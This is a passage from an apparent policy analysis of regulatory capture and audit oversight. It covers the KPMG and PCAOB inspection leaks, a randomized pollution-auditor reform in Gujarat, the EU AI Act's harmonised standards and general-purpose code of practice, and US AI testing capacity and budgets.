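Firms can also prepare for an inspection if they know where the inspectors will look. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG, one of the four remaining large firms, obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to examine. Some of the information came from a former PCAOB employee whom KPMG had hired, and some from a current PCAOB employee who wanted a job at KPMG. KPMG staff went back over the paperwork for those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to settle SEC charges over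 the leaks and over cheating by its staff on training exams.

The scandal suggests that inspections put pressure on KPMG, which would otherwise have had little reason to obtain the lists. It also meant that some inspection results described audits KPMG had specially prepared. The PCAOB paid competitive salaries, but jobs at large accounting firms still attracted some of its staff.

### New leadership at the PCAOB

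In July 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, pushed out the head of the PCAOB, Erica Williams. In January 2026 the SEC appointed Logothetis, a retired partner of the accounting firm Ernst & Young, to lead the PCAOB (Ho, 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent to $362.1 million and the chairman's pay by about half. In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, Atkins (2026) called the budget an initial step in returning the PCAOB to its core mission.

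When the PCAOB delayed its quality control standard in August 2025, the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, worried that the delay might be a tactic to keep the standard from taking effect until a new board could withdraw it. The new board kept the standard but loosened it. In September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) dropped a requirement that the largest firms have an outside check on their quality control. It also cut the time firms must keep quality control records from seven years to five and let them choose the date of their annual evaluation. The SEC approved the changes on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

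Some of these changes probably save money with little harm to investors. It hardly matters whether a firm evaluates itself in September or March. Dropping the outside check is more serious, because Logothetis also wants PCAOB inspections to concentrate more on firms' quality control systems. The more inspectors rely on those systems, the more important it is that somebody independent has tested them.

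In *'A New Day at the PCAOB'*, the law firm Gunderson Dettmer expected lighter oversight from the new board and noted that many audit firms had objected to the previous board's record fines. This does not prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, since nobody has shown that audit firms caused the change of leadership. But the PCAOB's policy did change with the government, as the rules on blowout preventers had.

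### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Sarbanes-Oxley left the basic market for audits in place. Three former SEC chairmen had asked Congress to make companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress only ordered a study of the idea. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally altered outside auditors' incentives. They had persuaded Gujarat's pollution regulator to try such a reform.

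A court had required Gujarat's most polluting plants to hire private auditors since 1996. An auditor visited a plant three times a year, measured its pollution and sent a report to the regulator. The safeguards looked strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could ban those who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, so Gujarat already had the kind of rotation that Congress had declined to impose.

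The safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely looked at them.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 in a treatment group and left the other 240 under the existing system. They made four changes for the treatment group:

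- The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. The researchers had raised the money for the pool themselves.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
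- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To score an auditor, the researchers took the auditor's reading for each pollutant, subtracted the repeat reading and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the repeat readings, a measure of how widely they varied. They averaged these scores separately for six water pollutants and three air pollutants, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings on average, and a negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution.

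Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants in the control group. The auditors there did not know this might happen, and the results did not affect their pay. The researchers could therefore compare reported and repeated readings under both systems.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, and that 73 per cent had readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the repeat readings, only 19 per cent of plants fell in that range and 59 per cent were above the limit. Auditors were apparently inventing figures that were low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

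The pattern held across the pollutants. The following percentages come from the study's estimates of how often readings were within the legal limit.

| | Existing system | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit according to the auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Within the limit according to the repeat reading | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The treatment reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the new system, so better auditors do not explain the result. Auditors who had filed false reports could file accurate ones when their incentives changed.

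About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. The improvement was mainly in water pollution, with no clear effect on air. Part of the difference came from a few control plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

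The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Those plants were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports therefore changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

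### Why the trial cannot show which change worked

Every treatment plant received the whole package, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of its parts. Testing each part alone would have needed many more plants. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay without checks lets auditors keep the extra money and go on inventing figures. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still wins business, which works against the checks. If auditors had been randomly assigned but paid the old price, that price would not have covered the cost of taking measurements.

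There is some evidence on two of the parts, pay for accuracy and repeated readings. Relative to the control group, pollution reported by auditors in the treatment group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors of control plants reported more accurately after the colleges had recently repeated one of their readings. Both findings are plausible, but neither comes from random assignment, so another change at the same time could have contributed.

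This limits what we can learn from the trial about American financial audits. The PCAOB already inspects auditors and can punish them, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. The trial compared the full package with a system that had almost no checking, so it cannot show how much central assignment and payment would add where a regulator already inspects auditors. It also lasted only two years, and in a permanent system the engineering colleges might begin to collude with the auditors they check.

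The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. The benefit estimate depends on strong assumptions about the damage pollution does, but even a fifth of those benefits would have exceeded the cost.

### What would be different for AI

Some American states are beginning to require outside audits of AI developers, and some proposals would have a central body assign the auditors. Gujarat had more certified auditors willing to take part than the experiment needed, and engineering colleges that could check their work without competing for it. By contrast, few organisations can test a frontier model well, and many of the people who can have worked for a developer or may want to. If only three firms are qualified, a developer assigned one at random this year will probably be assigned it again soon, and a regulator that bans one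 loses a third of its auditors. An auditor may also need a long time to learn how a developer works. For such cases Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year, which would make a small pool of auditors less of a problem but give each auditor more time to grow close to the company.

A repeat check also requires both parties to measure the same quantity in the same way. In Gujarat, auditors and colleges measured the concentration of a chemical with the same equipment and standard procedures. AI testers have no such agreed quantity. In the earlier example of 100 hacking tasks, an honest auditor who allowed one try per task would report a score of about 10 per cent, while an honest checker who allowed ten would report about 65 per cent. Paying auditors for accuracy would then reward them for guessing the checker's method.

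A government could solve part of this problem by specifying the number of tries, the tools and the treatment of safeguards in advance. With one try per task, two honest testers would get scores within about eight percentage points of each other 95 per cent of the time, so a much larger gap would need explaining. Repeat checks might be easier than in Gujarat, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the tested model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. But somebody in government would have to write the procedure and revise it as models improved.

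Other parts of an AI audit produce no score, such as a judgement on whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Financial auditors make similar judgements, and PCAOB inspectors check whether the auditor collected enough evidence to support them. An AI regulator could do the same without an agreed quantity to measure, but its inspectors would need to know enough to have done the audit themselves.

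## The EU AI Act: technical standards and the code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is a binding law that leaves most of its technical detail to other texts. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed and not in response to a disaster. Legislators allowed years for the technical rules to be written, but most were still unfinished when the Act's main duties were due to apply.

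The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are sold for purposes such as hiring, education, justice and critical infrastructure, or built into products as safety components. Two private standards bodies write harmonised standards that set out those duties in detail. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and a group of independent experts drafted a code of practice for their developers.

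### What the Act leaves open

EU product laws have worked this way since 1985. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that the law sets "essential requirements" and leaves manufacturers some freedom in how to meet them. The table pairs phrases from the AI Act with the standards that are supposed to spell out what they mean. The standards' status in July 2026 comes from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government.

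| Duty | Wording of the Act | Standard | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable" | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Data | "Sufficiently representative" | prEN 18284 | Draft |
| Human oversight | People can "effectively" oversee the system | prEN 18229-3 | Draft |
| Accuracy | "An appropriate level" | prEN 18281, for computer vision | Draft |
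| Quality management | Written policies, procedures and instructions | EN 18286 | Published |

The AI Act's call for "an appropriate level" of accuracy doesn't settle whether a program that sorts job applications correctly 90 per cent of the time is accurate enough. Somebody has to decide how to measure accuracy, on which applicants, and what level is enough. Engineers have settled such questions for toys and medical devices for decades. But the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights, according to two academics cited in *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. How much bias to allow in a hiring program is partly a political question, and a committee of engineers has no special authority to answer it.

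### From request to presumption of compliance

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standards, to write standards on ten aspects of AI. It left out a third body, ETSI, reportedly because American and Chinese companies had too much influence there. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they had set up in 2021.

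Experts draft the text in JTC 21's working groups, where they represent themselves and their employers. The draft then goes to the "Enquiry", a public consultation run through national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. Those bodies then normally hold a final vote. Each decides its position in a national committee that mirrors JTC 21, so a company can try to influence the result in several countries at once.

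The Commission then assesses the finished standard. Its checklist covers whether the text is clear enough to rule out arbitrary choices and whether others could repeat the tests. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard, and the presumption of compliance takes effect. The European Parliament or a member state can still object formally.

A company may prove its compliance some other way, but following the standard is easier and safer. For most high-risk systems, the company also carries out the assessment itself, so there is often no outside check before the sale. A weak standard would therefore do more damage than it would if government inspectors tested every product.

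The Commission can send a standard back or refuse to cite it, but it may not write the technical content. In early 2025 the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was "not responsible for the content they produce". A year later, it told an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that this quotation was incomplete, and acknowledged that it had a central role before, during and after drafting. It had registered seven officials as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office's regulation and compliance unit.

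### One duty compared: quality management and the meaning of risk

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. International standards bodies had already published a standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. A Microsoft employee edited both that standard and JTC 21's work on the subject. According to one member of both JTC 21 and the international committee, American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001.

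The Act and ISO/IEC 42001 use "risk" differently. In the Act, risk combines the probability and severity of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risk to the organisation and its goals. Suppose a company finds that its hiring program wrongly rejects 300 qualified older applicants a year. Correcting the fault would cost €400,000, and the company expects to lose €100,000 in lawsuits and sales if it does nothing. A manager who weighs only the company's interests would leave the fault alone. Under the Act's definition, the harm to the applicants counts regardless of how much the company loses.

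The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17, which covers quality management. JTC 21 instead worked through the subject line by line, keeping international wording where it fitted the Act. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC announced the result, EN 18286, as the first standard written to support the Act (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026).

EN 18286 gives requirements and guidance for setting up, running and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. Article 17 requires, among other things, procedures for testing an AI system, and a quality management standard can make those procedures more thorough and easier to check. But a standard that covers both exam marking and medical devices can hardly set an accuracy level for each. A company could follow it closely and still sell an inaccurate product, unless another standard set a minimum accuracy.

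The same weakness affected the oil industry's safety guide that American officials made binding after Deepwater Horizon. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, acknowledged that standards bodies tend to focus on processes, which makes it harder to enforce a particular outcome. In the standard's defence, Article 17 itself requires procedures. The drafts on risk, data and bias will be a harder test, because there the Act requires a result without specifying the level to be met.

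### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else took part. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added others whom members had named in posts, and checked other public material such as conference profiles. It found 143 people:

- 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent of the total.
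- 23, or 16 per cent, came from universities and think tanks.
- 13, or 9 per cent, came from civil society.

More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, but most of those companies had one representative. Microsoft, IBM and China's Huawei had four each.

The count covers 143 people, but the Commission estimated that more than 200 experts took part. If the true number was 200 and all 143 were members, the share from corporations and consultancies was between 39 per cent (if none of the missing 57 came from them) and 68 per cent (if all did). The method may overcount consultants, because they have an obvious reason to advertise such work to clients, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online.

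According to the Commission, a March 2025 questionnaire by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness showed instead that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two figures may conflict less than they appear to, because a self-employed consultant could be an "independent" in one count and part of industry in the other. People who care about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to answer the questionnaire. The Commission had accepted in January 2025 that industry supplied the majority. In their statement to the Ombudsman, CEN and CENELEC described their newsletters and websites but did not address the count.

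Attendance also costs money, since a company pays a membership fee to each national body it joins and its experts usually cover their own travel. Large companies can join in every country where they have an office. One expert recalled that people from seven countries who supported the same point all turned out to have the same line manager. Industry supplied more than half of the French committee's members and 30 of the Dutch committee's 52. The British committee had two civil society members out of 89. An officer on one national committee said that about 20 people really followed the work and at most five wrote the text.

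The EU funds some opposition through grants to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers in standards work. The grants average about €4.2 million a year in total and cover standards of every kind, not only those for AI. The organisations cannot vote, but they can hold important posts. The small businesses' organisation runs the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management, and the trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The consumers' organisation, ANEC, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

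### Whether the companies changed the text

Companies with a majority on a committee can weaken a standard, but the majority does not show that they did. The study of American air pollution rules could compare what industry asked for with what the agency changed, because the agency had to keep a public record. JTC 21's working drafts, comments and minutes are confidential, so outsiders cannot make the same comparison.

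The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is the best evidence available, and it supports both sides. Large companies did not get the text they wanted, partly because the Commission could refuse to cite it, which is evidence against the idea that they controlled the outcome. But the dispute delayed work on quality management for more than a year. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that companies caused such delays deliberately to keep the work at the international level. They offered no proof, and a real disagreement about the meaning of risk would have taken time anyway.

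Companies may have more influence over the text that drafting starts from. More than a third of the standards under development at JTC 21 in late 2024 closely resembled international ones. Of the seven international texts with a named editor, six had an editor from a company. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the work, said drafting often begins with a call for contributions, and whoever already has an internal policy can frame the draft.

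None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. The Commission also reasonably argues that turning law into engineering requires people who build the technology. Secrecy is harder to defend. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to apply the rules for its own expert groups on conflicts of interest, membership and transparency. The Commission replied that requiring experts to declare no conflict of interest would exclude every company that sells AI. That is a good argument against the declaration, but publishing each expert's employer would exclude nobody. The Commission also said it would have to assess how wider disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

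### What the courts have decided

In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held in James Elliott Construction, a dispute over stone used in an Irish building, that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private body wrote it. The court relied on the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting in detail. On 5 March 2024, in a case that two non-profit groups had brought to obtain toy safety standards, the court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

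The Commission argues that this right begins only when it cites a standard, because until then the text has no legal effect. It says it must refuse access to drafts and minutes because releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also says it has no record of the experts' employers, since the online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. When the Commission decides whether to give a text legal effect, it therefore has no official record of who employed the experts who wrote it.

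European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had not decided whether the public may also see minutes and lists of participants. Her office then asked the Commission on 27 November to make the work more transparent, according to its *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to do so.

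Once the Commission has cited a standard, a member of the public can read it and complain, but changing it means going back to the committee. Outsiders can comment earlier, during the Enquiry, but without seeing the record of who proposed each clause or why.

### Missed deadlines and the Digital Omnibus

The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025. It then revised its request and extended the deadline to August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing that was later updated. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines.

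In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts and send them back to the working groups for final comments. If national bodies approved a draft at the Enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a final vote. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

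These measures saved time but put outsiders at some disadvantage. When CEN and CENELEC skip the final vote, they deal with comments from the Enquiry only in the standard's next version. A standard could therefore be published with a dangerous gap that a consumer group had already pointed out. The small drafting group also gave more influence to people who already had the resources to take part. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and promised to start on the next versions immediately after publication. In 2003, the American audit regulator made a similar promise to review the standards it had borrowed, and some of them lasted two decades.

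The EU then postponed the law's main duties for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties were due to apply. It delayed the duties for systems in areas such as hiring and education by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. The reasons given in the regulation include late standards and slow preparations by national governments.

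A private committee's delays helped to postpone duties in a law passed by the European Parliament and the member states. The extra time was defensible, because a company can't easily comply with "an appropriate level of accuracy" when nobody has defined it. But the precedent gives anyone who gains from delay a reason to slow the drafting. The Commission's original proposal would have started the duties once standards and other guidance were ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. The final law fixed the dates, so further delay at JTC 21 will not postpone the duties unless legislators change the law again.

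The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was more than three years after the Commission first requested standards. A week later, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the AI Act, and the others, including those on risk management and data, were in development.

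### The power to write common specifications

Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline or deliver an inadequate text. Following these specifications gives a company the same presumption of compliance as following a harmonised standard. A company that doesn't follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

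The missed deadlines of 2025 were the kind of failure that Article 41 describes. But the Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans for common specifications and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. It said it valued a process that reflects current technology and a consensus between industry and society.

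The Commission did not say that it lacked the staff, but its account of its own work makes this a plausible part of the explanation. In February 2025 it reviewed every draft standard for the AI Act, using about a dozen officials from several units and its in-house research centre. They found problems, including the level of detail in the technical requirements, which shows some ability to judge other people's drafts. Writing replacements would have been much more work, because the Commission would have had to choose tests and limits, try them out and defend them against companies' objections. Using its own staff for the review was a modest step towards independence, since the Commission had previously used the consultancy Ernst & Young for such checks, and that firm had people on JTC 21.

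The Commission also has less bargaining power if JTC 21 knows that the Commission has no fallback draft, because rejecting a weak standard would then leave companies with no standard, possibly just before a deadline. A finished draft specification on risk management would make it easier to reject a weak standard, even if the Commission never adopted the draft.

### A code for general-purpose models

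The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. All developers must meet documentation and copyright requirements, with some exceptions for open models. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards on these duties and had instead pointed developers to the code of practice.

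The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, and several academics. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in the process. The chairs published three drafts for comment between November 2024 and March 2025. They published the final code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late, which was a shorter delay than that of the standards.

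Developers commented on the drafts and had workshops with the chairs that other groups could not attend. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory predicted that companies would do most of the work, and it later returned to the subject in *Coded for Privileged Access*. The workshops gave companies a better chance to persuade the chairs, but unlike in JTC 21, the people who decided the wording did not work for the companies.

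The first draft of the code required every signatory to assess large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The second draft narrowed this to illegal discrimination. The third moved it to a list of risks that companies might consider, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the code was narrowing the law. The final version requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but each company judges whether its model poses one.

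The change suited developers, who had argued for a shorter list. There was also a legal argument for it, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and much simpler software can also discriminate. The drafts don't show which argument persuaded the chairs. The protest apparently had some effect, since the final text required companies to look for risks that the third draft had left optional. Outsiders could follow these changes because the drafts were public.

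### What the code leaves to the companies

The code requires each signatory to have a safety framework, test its models and report to the AI Office. Each company defines its own risk tiers, explains which ones it considers acceptable and decides whether its model qualifies. Independent experts wrote the code, but they left developers to set the level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. They had a reason, because researchers don't agree on how to measure most of these risks, and a threshold chosen in 2025 could have been useless a year later.

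Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company cannot find a suitable evaluator after a public search. The company appoints the evaluator, as American companies appoint their auditors. A shortage of qualified evaluators makes the second exception easier to use, though the company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when making its own decision.

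Even the code's less technical rules, such as those on how companies organise themselves, needed more explanation. Signatories commit to assigning four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In October 2026, more than a year after the code appeared, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret this commitment that adds priorities and a detailed checklist. If the AI Office uses such guidance when it judges companies, the government could gradually take over from them in deciding what the code requires in practice.

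Most leading Western developers signed the code in the summer of 2025, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

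Signing a code of practice protects a company less than following a harmonised standard. The Digital Omnibus confirms that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of compliance, although companies may rely on a code that has passed an official assessment. It also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU through a binding act. The AI Office can therefore still find that a signatory broke the law. This gives it more freedom to act than a supervisor that must accept compliance with a standard, provided its staff can tell when a company's reasoning is poor.

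### The AI Office's people and powers

The Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, and by 2025 it had more than 125 staff. Not all of them are supervisors, because the Office also funds research and promotes the use of AI. One unit deals with regulation and compliance and another with AI safety. The Commission told the Ombudsman that these two units had in-house technical expertise in AI.

Recruitment is difficult. The Office's first public call, in 2024, offered technology specialists fixed-term posts on the EU's ordinary pay scales, far below what a leading AI company pays. Legislators evidently saw a shortage, or the risk of one, because the Digital Omnibus says that the Commission should give the Office "a sufficient number of permanent personnel" with technical expertise. But the passage is in the preamble, which explains the law but creates no duty, and it does not change the EU's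 budget process.

Contractors provide some of the skills the Commission could not hire quickly. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help in assessing risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. But many firms that can test frontier models also want developers as clients.

The Act also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who may not work for AI developers. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and can help with evaluation methods. Members serve part-time, so the panel is better suited to giving advice and warnings than to reading every company's safety report.

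The Office's legal powers are much stronger than its staffing. On 2 August 2026 it began to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. It can demand documents and test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The FAA had comparable authority over Boeing in 2018 but did not know what to examine.

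The Office's workload is also growing. The Digital Omnibus put it in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. When a national authority asks it to act on one of these systems, the Office has four months to say whether it will. The Commission must also carry out the pre-sale checks on any of these systems that need an outside assessment. To do so, EU officials will have to apply standards to actual products, a task that JTC 21's drafts mostly leave to companies.

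It is too early to judge the AI Office by its fines. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first formal case, against the social network X, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. By December 2026, the AI Office had held its powers for only four months. A better early sign would be whether its staff had run their own tests on a frontier model and compared the results with the developer's report. They could do this without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

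## The United States after Claude Mythos: a small testing centre and a voluntary order

The US federal government had nothing comparable to the EU's AI Act when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model was so good at hacking that officials treated it as a matter of national security, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities. The crisis was over what AI models could do, and it tested how quickly the government could judge them. The government had a small testing centre that depended on companies' cooperation. Within two months, the president also issued an executive order asking companies to cooperate further.

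### The first weeks

To break into a large organisation, an attacker has to find a weakness, write code that exploits it, get in, and then move from one machine to the next. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, considers Mythos and GPT-5.5 a significant jump in AI models' ability to carry out large attacks on their own. Hackers can also now use AI to exploit a newly discovered flaw within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). The security firm Mandiant said in March that patches lagged behind exploits by an average of seven days.

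Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws first, so early access to the models was valuable. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is supposed to defend the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access weeks after the release. Meanwhile, the White House hastily set up a task force from several agencies, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting.

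IFP says the government was largely unprepared despite more than a year of warnings. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had done "no preparatory work". Khan had some reason to criticise his successors, but CISA's lack of access supports his complaint. Bank regulators were better prepared in 2009 because they already employed the examiners they needed.

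Federal hiring typically takes months, which is too slow for a crisis in which days matter, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025). Keeping hundreds of specialists permanently on staff at competitive salaries would cost too much and would probably be impossible under federal pay ceilings. The paper therefore looks at ways to bring in outside experts for short periods. Many would probably come from AI companies, giving the government up-to-date knowledge but not much independence.

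### CAISSI's names, tasks and powers

The government's main centre for testing advanced AI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus more on national security and foreign competitors. In autumn 2026 President Trump had the government call AI "super intelligence", and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

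CAISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. The centre renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

CAISSI leads the government's unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks and is industry's main point of contact in government. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. These roles create a conflict similar to that of the Minerals Management Service, which both promoted offshore drilling and policed it. CAISSI's conflict is milder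 because it collects no revenue from AI companies and has no rules to enforce against them.

### How IFP arrived at $84 million

IFP estimated what it would cost CAISSI to do everything the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan asked of it. It sorted the tasks into four groups and estimated the staff each would need after consulting people at leading testing organisations. Developing tests and standards would cost $24.6 million a year. Running the tests and monitoring the field would cost $13.7 million, sharing findings and shaping international standards $10.2 million, and bringing AI experts into government $3.5 million. These add up to $52 million, and support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing bring the total to as much as $84 million.

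The estimate assumes that each employee costs about $351,000 a year, which is the top salary on the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, $195,200, multiplied by 1.8 to cover other employment costs. IFP adds 10 per cent for further overheads, then 10 per cent of the new total for contracts and 8 per cent for computing. Dividing each budget by the resulting cost per employee gives a rough idea of how many people it would support.

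| | Annual budget | Left for staff: budget ÷ (1.10 × 1.18) | People at $351,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available in fiscal 2026 | $15 million | $11.6 million | 33 |
| Limited centre | $26 million | $20.0 million | 57 |
| Fully equipped centre | $84 million | $64.7 million | 184 |

The limited centre could run basic tests on new American and foreign models and write baseline standards, but it would have little time to work with industry or foreign governments. Of the $15 million available in 2026, $10 million came from Congress and $5 million from a federal technology fund, as half of a $10 million loan spread over two years.

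Some of the assumptions look optimistic. IFP uses one salary for everyone, which it admits is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers, who would need special pay arrangements. Its 8 per cent for computing is about $5.7 million a year for the fully equipped centre. Giving a model ten tries at each hacking task instead of one costs roughly ten times as much, so thorough testing could use up the computing budget quickly. IFP also expects many tests to last for years before they need major updates, although tests designed for earlier models often become too easy for new ones.

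IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI testing if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does. That figure is a poor guide to what CAISSI needs, because testing a model costs the same however large the government is.

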